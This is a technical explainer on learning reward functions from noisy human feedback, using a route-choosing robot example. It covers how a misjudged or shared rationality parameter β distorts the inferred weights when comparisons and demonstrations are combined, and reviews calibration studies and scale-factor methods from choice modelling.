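Suppose one unit of quiet and one unit of shade are each worth one unit of reward to Ruth. The robot always asks her to compare two equally shady routes that differ by one unit of quiet. Her drives reveal only her taste for shade. For simplicity, we treat each drive as a single choice between two routes that differ by one unit of shade. If β is 2 for comparisons and 0.5 for drives, she picks the quieter route in 88% of comparisons and the shadier route in 62% of drives.

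The robot assumes β = 1 for both. To explain why Ruth picks the quieter route 88% of the time, it needs a gap of 2 units, and to explain the 62% it needs a gap of 0.5. It therefore concludes that she values quiet four times as much as shade. In general, for a feature that only one kind of feedback varies:

fitted weight = true weight × true β / assumed β

More data doesn't help, because the shares of 88% and 62% are correct and more answers would only confirm them. After 100 answers of each kind, the robot's estimates would typically be 2 for quiet and 0.5 for shade, with standard errors of about 0.31 and 0.21, so it would be almost certain that quiet matters more. With the correct values of β, both estimates would be about 1, with standard errors of 0.15 for quiet and 0.41 for shade, so the robot would also correctly treat its estimate for shade as very uncertain.

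This mistake can make the robot choose the wrong route. If one route has an extra unit of quiet and another has three extra units of shade, Ruth prefers the shady route by two units. The robot values the quiet at 2 and the three units of shade at 1.5, so it takes the quiet route. It makes the same mistake whenever the shady route offers between one and four extra units of shade for each extra unit of quiet on the other route.

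The table shows what the robot would learn with other assumptions.

| Assumed β, comparisons | Assumed β, drives | Weight of quiet | Weight of shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |

No shared value gives equal weights, but the last row does, even though both of its values are half the true ones, because only their ratio affects the trade-off. With a single source of feedback, there is no such ratio to get wrong. For example, *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) sets the noise of its demonstrators to 1 by measuring rewards in units of that noise. With two kinds of feedback, a researcher can still set one β to 1, but then has to find out how large the other is relative to it.

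The same mechanism shifted the Stockholm bus commuters' weights when Bradley and Daly let the noise vary by pick. Real demonstrations are more complicated because they consist of many steps. The rule for fitted weights still holds if the learner values each action as though the person acted perfectly afterwards, but it is only approximate with the "soft" value that Ghosal and colleagues use.

### Noise that differs between features

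Uneven attention can cause this distortion even within one kind of feedback. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. The laptop matters to them, but it is hard to control everything at once. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β:

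P(demonstration) is proportional to exp(sum over features i of βᵢ × wᵢ × amount of feature i)

The formula contains only the product of βᵢ and the feature's weight wᵢ, so the demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but wasn't attending to it. A learner with one β for all features will infer a low weight for the laptop, and the robot will carry coffee too close to it.

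The method looks for features that varied more than they would have if the person had been attending to them. The robot names these features and asks for more demonstrations. The learner then assigns the neglected features a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. This is the same remedy as using separate β values for Ruth's comparisons and drives.

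Merker and colleagues tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm. They told everyone about all four goals of the task, so that nobody would neglect a feature just because they hadn't heard of it. They scored the behaviour that the learned reward function favoured, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The changes are small, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate β values. Merker and colleagues considered separate values justified only when the robot had named a feature, so both the request and the weighting differed. They also tuned the high and low values on simulated people rather than measuring real ones.

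### When does the order of the options change?

A shared noise level does much less damage if both kinds of feedback vary the features in the same way. Suppose half of Ruth's comparisons and half of her drives test quiet, the other halves test shade, and the gap is always one unit. If the robot receives equally many comparisons and drives, she picks the better option 75% of the time for each feature. If the robot assumes a β of 1, it gives both features a weight of 1.11. It therefore trades them off correctly and ranks routes as Ruth would.

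The robot still gets its confidence wrong. With the true values of β, one comparison provides about as much information about a weight as seven drives, but the robot treats one comparison and one drive as equally informative. It therefore needs more answers than it would with the true values, and with only a few answers it can easily get the order wrong by chance. An error in the overall size of the weights can also matter if the robot has to balance them against something with a known value. With a weight of 1.11, it would accept battery use valued at up to 1.11 units for an improvement worth only 1.

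The gaps have to be similar too. Suppose both kinds of feedback test both features equally often, but the routes always differ by one unit of quiet or by three units of shade. The robot then learns weights of 1.11 for quiet and 0.76 for shade. When the gap is large, Ruth's careful answers are almost perfect but her careless ones still contain many mistakes, and no single β fits that mixture at both gap sizes. This error is much smaller than the fourfold error above, but it would still change how the robot ranks some routes.

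In practice, different kinds of feedback seldom vary the features to the same degree. An engineer chooses which routes to compare, but what we can learn from Ruth's drives depends on the roads and her habits. If every street near her house is equally loud, we can't tell from her drives how much she values quiet.

### What one wrong answer can do

There is a particular danger in assuming that people are more accurate than they are. Suppose the robot considers two opposite hypotheses, that Ruth prefers the river path by one unit or that she prefers the main road by one unit. The river path is the right answer, but she picks the main road by mistake. This multiplies the odds against the truth by e^β, where β is the value the robot assumes:

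| Assumed β | Odds against the truth multiply by | Belief in the truth, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 38% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 12% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.7% |

If Ruth's true β is 0.5, she makes this mistake 38% of the time, and there is a 32% chance that most of her three answers are wrong. If they are, a robot that assumes β = 5 will give the wrong route a probability of at least 99.3%. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 may give it only 62%, and would have good reason to ask again.

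Both robots favour the same route, because with two hypotheses and one kind of feedback, the majority of answers determines which hypothesis is more likely. But the overconfident robot stops asking, or takes a risk it would otherwise have avoided. With more than two hypotheses, a high β can also change which one seems most likely, because a single glaring mistake can rule out the true reward function even if that function explains every other answer well.

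### Is a low β the safer guess?

Ghosal and colleagues recommended in 2022 that anyone who can't estimate β accurately should err on the low side. In their simulations, assuming too high a β led to much more regret, while assuming too low a β did little harm. They supported the advice with three propositions, which are weaker than they look.

The printed proof of one proposition is flawed. The proposition states that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is always a best fit to their choice, whatever finite β the learner assumes. If this were right, a low β would do no harm even when the person is perfect. The proof uses only the numerator of the softmax, exp(β × r(c)), and drops the denominator. It also requires the chosen option to have at least as high a reward under the true function as under any other function, but a perfect choice guarantees only that the option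 has a higher reward than the other options under the true function.

Their own simulation setup allows a counterexample. Each reward function in it gives a number to each of four tile colours, and the squares of the four numbers add up to 1. Suppose the true function gives blue 0.8, red 0.6 and the other two colours 0. A person who makes no mistakes picks a blue tile over a red one. If the learner assumes a β of 1, the true function gives this choice a probability of 55%, while a function that gives blue 0.71 and red −0.71 gives it 80%. The second function therefore fits the choice better, although it is wrong about red and makes a narrow preference look strong.

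More varied questions reduce this problem. If the person also picks red over green, the two answers together have a probability of 36% under the true function and 27% under the wrong one. When the questions cover all the features evenly, exaggerations in different directions tend to cancel out. A low β is therefore often harmless when the person makes no mistakes, but this depends on the questions, and the proposition doesn't prove it in general.

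Another proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β increases. The proof covers only the two extremes. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing, and as β grows without limit it rules out every reward function under which the person's choice wasn't the best one. Between these extremes, confidence can fall as β increases. Suppose the robot knows that Ruth prefers the river path but not whether the difference is 0.1 units or 2 units, and starts at 50% for each. She picks the river path. With β = 0 the robot stays at 50%. With β = 1 its belief in the larger difference rises to 63%, but with β = 100 it returns to about 50%, because a person that careful would pick the river path in either case. The proposition holds for the two opposite hypotheses in the table above, which is the situation that matters most for overconfidence.

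The main point of the remaining proposition is correct. If the person chooses an option whose true reward is d below that of the best option, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−β × d). This upper bound falls exponentially as β rises, but the probability itself can rise at first. If three routes are worth 1, 0.9 and −5, the probability of picking the middle one is 33% with β = 0, 47% with β = 1 and 27% with β = 10. Someone who picks the middle route looks more like a person with a moderate β than like one who guesses, because they avoided the terrible route.

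The propositions give a good reason not to assume a very high β when people make mistakes. But a lower value isn't always better, since a robot that assumes β = 0 learns nothing from Ruth's feedback.

### Why a low β can still distort a combination

The advice is less safe when a robot combines several kinds of feedback. In the example with quiet and shade, if the robot correctly assumes β = 0.5 for drives and cautiously uses 0.5 for comparisons too, it gives quiet a weight of 4 and shade a weight of 1. Underestimating β for comparisons makes the robot exaggerate how much Ruth cares about quiet rather than discount her comparisons, because a careless person would pick the quieter route 88% of the time only if the difference mattered a lot to them.

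With few answers, the effect is reversed. Suppose the robot's initial belief about the weight of quiet is a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation 1. The table shows the most probable weight after some of Ruth's comparisons. The true weight is 1 and her true β is 2.

| Answers so far | Assumed β = 0.5 | Assumed β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One, and it is correct | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 100, of which 88 are correct | 3.0 | 0.97 |

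After one answer, the low β keeps the robot close to its starting belief. After 100 answers, the data outweigh that belief, and the robot overestimates the weight threefold. This error wouldn't matter if the robot learned only from comparisons and only had to rank routes by how quiet they are, but it matters when the robot also has to weigh quiet against shade. Underestimating β is therefore cautious only while data are scarce, or if the robot underestimates it by the same factor for every kind of feedback.

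Ghosal and colleagues report a sign of this problem in their appendix. Besides regret, they measured reward error, the squared difference between the inferred and true numbers for the four colours. When the default β was too low, reward error rose, but regret stayed about as low as with a fitted or correct β. Their explanation is that adding a constant to a reward function can leave the best behaviour unchanged.

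Shrinkage is probably a better explanation. Their robot acts on the average of all the reward functions it still considers possible, weighted by how likely they are. A low β leaves many functions plausible, and averaging functions that point in different directions gives small numbers. In the example with two opposite hypotheses, suppose Ruth correctly picks the river path and the robot assumes β = 1, which leaves it 73% sure of the truth. The average is then an advantage of 0.46, so the squared error is 0.29. With β = 5, the average is 0.99 and the error is almost zero. Both robots take the river path, so neither has any regret. By contrast, adding a constant to every tile could change behaviour in these simulations, because each episode ends when the agent reaches a goal square. A bonus for every tile would make it worth wandering around first.

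Low regret thus shows that the robot ranked the choices in the test correctly. The sizes of the rewards could still be wrong, which matters when the robot has to combine them with feedback about other features or with a known cost.

### Tests with deliberately wrong values

Two papers from 2026 look at what a wrong β does when demonstrations are the only feedback. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approach the question mathematically. They show that, as long as the mismatch is small, the rescaling of the rewards causes an extra loss of at most a constant multiplied by:

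(true β / assumed β − 1)²

Doubling the relative error in this formula quadruples the limit on the loss, and more demonstrations don't remove the bias. The squared term is 0.008 if the assumed β is 10% too high and 0.012 if it is 10% too low, so when data is plentiful, this limit is no reason to prefer a low guess. Villin and colleagues' measure of loss credits the robot for some randomness in its actions, so acting too decisively counts against it even if it ranks the actions correctly. A robot that always took the action it ranked highest would lose nothing from the rescaling alone.

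With little data, guessing a low β can help. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method on simulated demonstrators in grid worlds. They simulated demonstrators with four values of β, whose behaviour ranged from random to optimal, and trained the learner on each type while assuming each of the four values in turn. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with one, seven and 15 demonstrations. They measured success by comparing the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action.

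With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. The size of the effect depended on both the mismatch and the amount of data, and overall a slight underestimate did better than an overestimate. This is probably due in part to the prior Bajgar and colleagues place on the size of rewards, which keeps the learner from freely rescaling them to make up for a wrong β until it has enough data to outweigh the prior. Their result supports a slightly low guess for a small set of demonstrations. However, they didn't measure regret, and they used only one kind of feedback, so the test couldn't reveal errors in how a learner weighs different kinds against each other.

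Ghosal and colleagues also varied the assumed β for simulated demonstrators who gave too little weight to later rewards, and so didn't follow the softmax rule for the true rewards at any β. Lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 still brought the results closer to those with a fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse. This evidence is useful because real people don't follow the softmax rule exactly either.

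Ghosal and colleagues came closest to testing a shared noise level in simulations where the learner could ask for demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops, in which the person chooses when to halt the robot. A wrong β can do harm both when the learner decides what to ask for and when it interprets the answer. To separate these effects, they used the correct β values for one step and the default for the other.

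| | True β, demonstrations | True β, comparisons | True β, stops | Default β | Where correct values helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default too low for comparisons | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | Deciding what to ask for |
| Default too high for everything | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting the answers |

When comparisons were very reliable, the correct β mattered mainly because it led the learner to ask for them. Interpreting them with a β of 1 instead of 10 did less harm than failing to ask for them. When the default β was too high for every type of feedback, the learner still asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable type, but treated them as far more reliable than they were. In a further test, the default was again too high for every type, but comparisons were the most reliable. Correct β values then mattered both for choosing which feedback to ask for and for interpreting it.

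These results fit the advice to guess β low, but the learner in these tests could concentrate on one kind of feedback. When nearly all the answers are comparisons, rescaling the rewards compensates for most of the error from underestimating β. A robot that has to learn from whatever mixture of drives and answers Ruth has already given can't rely on this.

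## What happens when people are first tested on a known goal?

A robot doesn't have to guess how noisy Ruth is. It can first ask her to pursue a goal that it already knows, and see how much her mistakes cost. Ghosal and colleagues do this in a calibration phase, which works as follows:

1. The robot gives Ruth a reward function in writing, such as one point for every quiet street and minus one for every busy one.
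2. Ruth answers comparisons or gives demonstrations as if those points were all she wanted.
3. For each kind of feedback, the robot finds the β that makes her answers most probable.
4. It keeps those values while it learns what she really wants.

Because the robot knows the rewards in the third step, β is the only unknown in the softmax. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

log L(β) = sum over answers i of [β × r(cᵢ) − log(sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the choice set)]

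For comparisons, this is largest at the β for which the softmax predicts the total reward Ruth earned. Two people who earned the same total on the same questions therefore get the same β, even if one made a single terrible choice and the other made many small slips. For demonstrations, the value Q of each action replaces r. The "soft" version of Q depends on β, so the robot has to recalculate it for every β it tries.

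Researchers can't separate β from the size of the rewards using people's answers unless the goal is known, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a calibration reward function as necessary.

### How much do ten answers reveal?

Suppose Ruth compares ten pairs of routes, each with a gap of one unit, and gets nine right. The β that fits best is the one that predicts 90% correct answers:

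β = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only ten answers. The last column of the table gives the values of β compatible with the answers at the 95% level, using the likelihood above.

| Correct answers | Best-fitting β | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1.4 | 0 to 3.3 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.2 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 1.6 or more |
| 90 of 100 | 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.9 |

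The infinite estimate in the third row is a real danger. Someone whose β is 2.2 has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, and a robot that took it literally would rule out the true reward function the next time that person made a mistake. A cap on β, or a prior that makes huge values unlikely, prevents this.

The size of the gap also matters, because very close and very uneven pairs give little information about β. The gap is most informative when the person is right about 92% of the time. Even at that gap, it takes about 230 answers to bring the standard error down to 10% of β.

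*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) shows that a robot can work out the ratio of two people's βs without knowing the gap. It only needs their answers to the same question, provided that both people want the same thing. If Ruth picks the better route 90% of the time and her neighbour 75% of the time, her β is twice her neighbour's.

The paper tested this with two simulated teachers whose true βs were 0.01 and 1. After rescaling the estimates so that the larger was always 1, it reported a mean squared error of 0.061, which it described as accurate. But the rescaling automatically makes the larger estimate correct, so nearly all the error must be in the smaller one, which was typically off by about 0.25 or more.

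A calibrated β is only correct for rewards measured in the units used for calibration, and their example with medical tests shows how easily the units can go wrong. They give a symptom survey for COVID-19 a β of 0.36 and a laboratory test a β of 2.54, in a problem where the best and worst outcomes are 7.5 units apart. With that gap, the survey would be right 94% of the time and the laboratory test practically always. If the gap were one unit, the same values would give a more plausible 59% and 93%.

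### Simulated people who follow the softmax

Ghosal and colleagues first tried calibration on simulated people in their four-colour tile world, a 10-by-10 grid. Each move had a 10% chance of going astray, and the learner chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions.

The simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. For a stop, the person chooses among all the moments when the robot could halt on its planned route, and the softmax applies to the reward collected up to each moment.

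For each kind of feedback, the learner fit β to 20 answers, five about each of four known reward functions. It then received five answers about an unknown reward function. Ghosal and colleagues compared this learner with a default version that assumed β = 1 and an oracle version that used the true β. They scored all three by regret, scaled so that 0 is the best possible behavior and 1 is no better than random movement.

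The fitted version did about as well as the oracle for all three kinds of feedback. It clearly beat the default only when the person was noisier than the default implied, which is why the advice is to guess β low.

This is good evidence that 20 answers can be enough to avoid serious overconfidence, but weaker evidence that they are enough to estimate β accurately. Ghosal and colleagues report mean errors in β of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops, but these are hard to interpret without knowing how large the true values were. With 20 comparisons, the standard error is about a third of β even at the most informative gap. An average error of 0.06 is therefore plausible if β was around 0.2, but not if it was around 2.

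Two features of the simulations also favour calibration. All the candidate reward functions had the same overall size, so the default learner couldn't shrink the rewards to make up for an exaggerated β, as it could in many real applications. The fitted learner also used 25 answers in all, while the default used only five. A person with a single goal might do better to give all 25 answers about that goal. Calibration makes more sense if the robot can reuse the same β for many goals.

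The simulated people also erred exactly as the learner assumed. When Ghosal and colleagues gave them systematic biases instead, fitting β helped with some biases but not others.

### Seven people on a coloured grid

The seven participants in the user study, aged 21 to 58, worked with the same kind of grid. Over the five reward functions, each person gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. The screen always showed how many points each colour was worth. Reaching the goal square within 25 steps earned another 250 points, but the colours were worth enough that the shortest path wasn't always the best.

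The two tasks were very different:

| | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six steps a second | Unlimited |
| Control | Arrow keys, with the agent sliding on in its last direction if no key came in time | One key for the left route, another for the right |
| Help on screen | Current score and step number | Both routes, with the number of steps on each colour |
| Order | First | Second |

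At six steps a second, a demonstration took about four seconds. Participants could study the map for as long as they liked before starting, and practise both tasks without limit before the study began.

Ghosal and colleagues then held out each reward function in turn. They fitted β to a person's answers for the other four, then used that β to infer the fifth from the person's remaining answers. Five reward functions and seven people gave 35 trials. They compared the fitted β with a default of 1 in three conditions: learning from demonstrations, learning from comparisons, and letting the learner select whichever answer of either type was expected to be most informative.

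Fitting β significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34). The benefit was particularly large, and the evidence for it strongest, when the learner could select the feedback (p = 0.0001). This fits Ghosal and colleagues' explanation that a learner with β set to 1 for both tasks relies on demonstrations it shouldn't, whereas one with fitted values can use comparisons instead.

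The p-values are too small, though, because they were calculated as if the 35 trials were independent. Each person contributed five trials, and any two trials from the same person share most of their calibration data. A more cautious test would compare seven averages, one per person. The table shows roughly what that test would give, first if a person's five results were uncorrelated and then if they had a correlation of 0.5.

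| Feedback | Reported p | Seven averages, unrelated results | Seven averages, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Learner selects | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

So the benefit when the learner selects the feedback probably isn't due to chance, but the benefit for demonstrations alone could be.

### Was demonstrating really harder?

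Participants were close to optimal in their comparisons. They knew how many steps each route spent on each colour (for example, eight on blue and four on red) and what each colour was worth, so they could work out the better route with simple arithmetic. In the demonstrations, the same participants had a sixth of a second for each move, and a late key press counted as choosing a worse move.

Time pressure alone can lower β. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016), the fitted β of 30 people rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time they had to answer, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount to β.

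All participants also gave 25 demonstrations on the same grid before they started comparing, so practice may have improved their comparisons, or tiredness may have made them worse. A significant result for only one of the two tasks isn't evidence that their noise differs, because this can easily happen when the true effects are similar. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test the difference between the tasks directly or report the participants' fitted βs.

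The study therefore supports the claim that measuring the difference in noise between kinds of feedback can help the learner if an interface makes one kind much noisier than another. To find out whether demonstrating is noisier in itself, researchers would have to let people plan their moves one at a time without a clock, remove the tile counts, and randomise the order of the tasks. An experiment with timed comparisons and untimed demonstrations might well have produced the opposite result.

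### Known goals in later studies

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with more people or a fairer pair of interfaces. Several later studies gave people a known goal, but used it to score the learner. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), participants playing mushroom foragers learned to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from a stated reward function, then answered 30 questions under six such functions. *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing informative comparisons, used task instructions to define the true rewards. After six questions on a tabletop task, the rewards it inferred had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. Both studies could have used the same answers to estimate β.

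Many methods still assume a value for β. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) treats β as unknown and sets it to 1 (the calibration in the title concerns features, not noise). *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a single β in its formulas for demonstrations, comparisons, stops and corrections. Bajgar and colleagues note that most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations require the designer to specify β.

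### Correcting a driver's habits

Calibration can reveal consistent errors as well as the amount of noise. If Ruth always turns too late, a low β makes the robot give her steering less weight, but it would be more useful to know that her turns should come earlier.

In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) built a system that learns such habits. Participants sat at a steering wheel and watched 16 recorded drives of a simulated car, turning the wheel as they thought the car should turn. The first four drives were for practice. For the other 12, planning software had worked out the best steering at every moment, so the system could measure how far each person's steering differed from it and in which direction.

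A neural network learned from 76 people how to correct a person's steering, using a short numerical summary of that person's habits. For 42 new people, the system kept the network fixed and estimated only the summary. The summaries correlated moderately with how much people oversteered or understeered (−0.47) and with how early or late they reacted (0.49).

The correction improved the new people's steering signals by 37.6%, compared with 55% for the training group. The pilot study, *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021), reported a 63% improvement.

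The 42 people then taught a car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles, on a course that wasn't among the calibration drives. A car that learned from corrected steering reached the ball 2.1 times as often as one that learned from uncorrected steering, and 2.6 times as often as one that imitated the person's own driving. Each person taught all three cars, in random order. The advantage of corrected over uncorrected steering tended to be larger for people who reacted later (a correlation of 0.36).

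This study is stronger evidence for calibration than the seven-person study because it has six times as many people and a separate test task. But it supports a different kind of calibration. The system learned how to steer rather than what the driver wanted, and it used only one kind of feedback at a time, so it didn't need an estimate of how reliable steering is relative to comparisons.

The method also depends on the planner's idea of good driving. If Ruth passes obstacles at a generous distance because she likes to, a system that compares her driving only with the planner's route will treat her preference as a habit to correct. Schrum and colleagues assume that a person's style stays constant, but expect this assumption to fail over longer periods. In a follow-up, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot used what it learned about people's habits to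 teach them to give better demonstrations.

### From an assigned goal to Ruth's own

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration assumes a researcher can "incept" a reward function, meaning get someone to adopt it as their own goal. Their user study tested whether β carries over from four goals to a fifth, but all five were assigned. It did not test whether β also holds for goals people choose themselves, as the robot needs it to when it learns from Ruth.

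Ruth's β from calibration can't simply carry over to her own goal, because it is measured in points. Calibration might measure how well she tells apart two routes that differ by one point, but not how many points the quiet of the river path is worth to her. The ratio of her β between tasks is more likely to carry over. If her β is four times as high for comparing as for driving when she plays for points, the robot can assume the same ratio for her own goal, which is enough to trade off features learned from different tasks.

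Even the ratio may change, because an assigned goal can make one task easier without helping with the other. The participants who gave demonstrations on the grid could watch their score change. Nobody can show Ruth a running score for a goal that the robot hasn't learned yet, so her real driving could be noisier than her driving during calibration.

An assigned goal can also make people's choices noisier, since they have to remember it and do sums. Economists have studied this by telling participants how much money each option is worth. *Discrete Choice under Oaths* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) found that only 56% of choices had the highest payoff when the payoffs were hypothetical, and 60% when they were real. *Are choice experiments reliable?* (Luchini and Watson, 2014) likewise found little evidence that paying participants or making the choices more salient helped. Some of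 these mistakes may come from the artificial values, and people might not make them when choosing what they actually like.

People may also bring their own standards to an assigned task. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots with each clip's score displayed above it. In some pairs, most of the volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other robot looked clumsy. The score was only there to help with close calls, so they weren't disobeying. But a researcher who calibrated β on that score would count their choices as errors.

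Even when everyone accepts the goal, it is unclear what counts as an error. Suppose a delivery van picks up a coin and drives away from its destination in one short clip, and ignores the coin and drives towards the destination in another. The first van has the higher score so far, but the second is likely to score more in the end. Most reward-learning methods are based on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher score so far. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's choices better fit a rule based on how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. If someone follows this second rule perfectly, a model that uses the first will still give them a low β.

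Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed that how a task is presented can change which rule people follow. They taught participants the reward function of a delivery game and then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. People's choices fit the first rule better when they were shown each path's score, and the second better when they were shown what each path gave up. In each analysis, the researchers scaled the known rewards by the best-fitting constant, which is the same as fitting β. A β measured with one display therefore needn't hold for another.

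In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to use one of the rules in the delivery game, then tested them in a space game with different rewards. The training carried over for the simpler rule, the score so far, but not for the harder one. The researchers suspect that learning the harder rule and a second game was too tiring.

These experiments also show that many people don't fully grasp the goals they are assigned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the data of 19 of 49 participants in one experiment and 33 of 60 in another, because they failed a comprehension test or preferred a path with the worst possible ending to one without it. Excluding them is reasonable when the aim is to compare rules, but in a calibration study it would remove some of the worst mistakes and make the estimate of β too high.

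Researchers could test whether the ratio carries over to Ruth's own goal without knowing what that goal is. If she is four times less noisy when comparing, a learner that assumes β = 1 for both tasks should infer weights about four times as large from her comparisons as from her drives. A very different ratio would mean that the calibration didn't hold for her own goal, or that she wants different things in the two tasks. Economists already run similar experiments. In *Comparing experimental auctions and real choice experiments in food choice*, Caputo, Lagoudakis and colleagues (2023) compared a choice task with three types of auction, using both assigned values and people's own tastes. Nobody seems to have done the same with comparisons and demonstrations.

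## Can the noise levels be learned from the feedback itself?

Testing Ruth on a goal the robot already knows takes extra time, and the result may not hold for her own goal. The robot could instead try to estimate the noise levels from the drives and answers she has already given.

Choice modellers have had a method for a similar problem since about 1990. They often have data on both revealed preferences, which are what people did, such as which car they bought, and stated preferences, which are what people say they would do in a hypothetical choice. Purchases have real consequences, but only hypothetical questions can cover a product that isn't on sale yet. To analyse the two kinds of data together, modellers have to allow for different amounts of noise in each.

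### One set of weights and a scale factor

The method has three steps:

1. Set the scale factor of one source to 1. By convention, this is the real behaviour.
2. Assume that each feature has the same weight in both sources.
3. Find the weights, and the scale factor λ (lambda) of the other source, that make all the choices together most probable.

As with the later picks in a ranking, the scale factor λ multiplies the reward in the softmax. If λ is 0.5, the second source's β is half the first's. The method gives only this ratio, but the ratio is enough to weigh features against each other correctly.

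Suppose Ruth's comparisons imply weights of 2 for quiet and 1 for shade. If her drives imply weights of 1 and 0.5, multiplying both comparison weights by 0.5 gives the drive weights. If her drives imply 1 and 1.2, no single factor works, because the factor is 0.5 for quiet and 1.2 for shade. Unless that mismatch is due to chance, she seems to want different things in the two tasks.

This check needs at least two shared weights. If quiet is the only one, a weight of 2 from Ruth's comparisons and 1 from her drives gives a factor of 0.5 whether she drives more erratically or cares half as much about quiet when she drives. If her comparisons vary only in quiet and her drives only in shade, the two sources share no weight, and the robot can't learn the ratio however much feedback she gives.

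To find out whether a mismatch could be due to chance, modellers use a likelihood-ratio test. They fit the two sources separately, then jointly with shared weights and one scale factor, and compare the log-likelihoods:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of the separate models − log-likelihood of the joint model)

If the weights are equal up to scale, LR roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of shared weights minus one, because the joint model replaces a second set of weights with a single factor. With two shared weights, LR exceeds 3.84 by chance 5% of the time, and with six, the 5% threshold is 11.07.

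The test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose Ruth makes 100 comparisons and 100 drives, half of each testing quiet and half testing shade, and we again treat each drive as a single choice. If she values the two features equally and her β is 2 for comparisons and 0.5 for drives, the robot will estimate a factor of about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.11, which is enough to rule out equal noise. But if she values the features equally when she compares and cares twice as much about shade as about quiet when she drives, with fitted weights of 1 and 0.5, the test will detect the difference less than 20% of the time.

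### Choosing a car on paper and in reality

Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999), in *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, applied the method to cars in California. In a 1993 survey, 4,656 households said which of six hypothetical vehicles they would buy. The vehicles ran on petrol, electricity, natural gas or methanol. About 15 months later, the researchers interviewed some of the households again and obtained usable data on 607 real purchases. They modelled these purchases as choices among 689 kinds of new and used vehicle.

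The table shows some of the weights from the two sources when fitted separately.

| Feature | Real purchases | Stated choices | Stated ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −0.337 | −0.184 | 0.55 |
| Running cost | −0.193 | −0.076 | 0.39 |
| Seconds to reach 30 mph | −0.329 | −0.064 | 0.19 |
| Top speed | 1.249 | 0.262 | 0.21 |
| Being a sports car | −0.733 | 0.925 | opposite signs |
| Pollution | 0.399 | −0.302 | opposite signs |

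In the joint model, purchases and stated choices share the same weights for the first four features and two driving-range terms, and the scale factor for stated choices is 0.45. So if a buyer would pick the better of two cars 90% of the time, someone answering the survey would pick it 73% of the time. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 6.2, below the threshold of 11.07, so the test doesn't reject the shared weights.

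That result is weaker than it sounds, since the ratios for these features differ so much. The test passes despite these differences because the purchases contain little information about speed or acceleration. In real cars, range, top speed and acceleration tend to increase together, and only the weights for price and running cost are at all precise.

No positive scale factor can reconcile weights with opposite signs. Of the 15 features that appeared in both sources, nine needed separate weights: pollution and eight features related to body type. The purchase data gave pollution a positive weight, as if people preferred cars that pollute more. Brownstone and colleagues point out that older cars pollute more because emission rules have tightened over time, so the purchase data can hardly separate pollution from age. For sports cars, they suspect that the stated choices are misleading, because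 the survey showed one to many households that had not planned to buy one, and a sports car is tempting when no money changes hands.

When Brownstone and colleagues allowed tastes to differ between households, the scale factor rose from 0.45 to 1.63, so the stated choices now seemed less noisy than the purchases. At 1.63, a buyer who is right 90% of the time corresponds to a survey respondent who is right 97% of the time.

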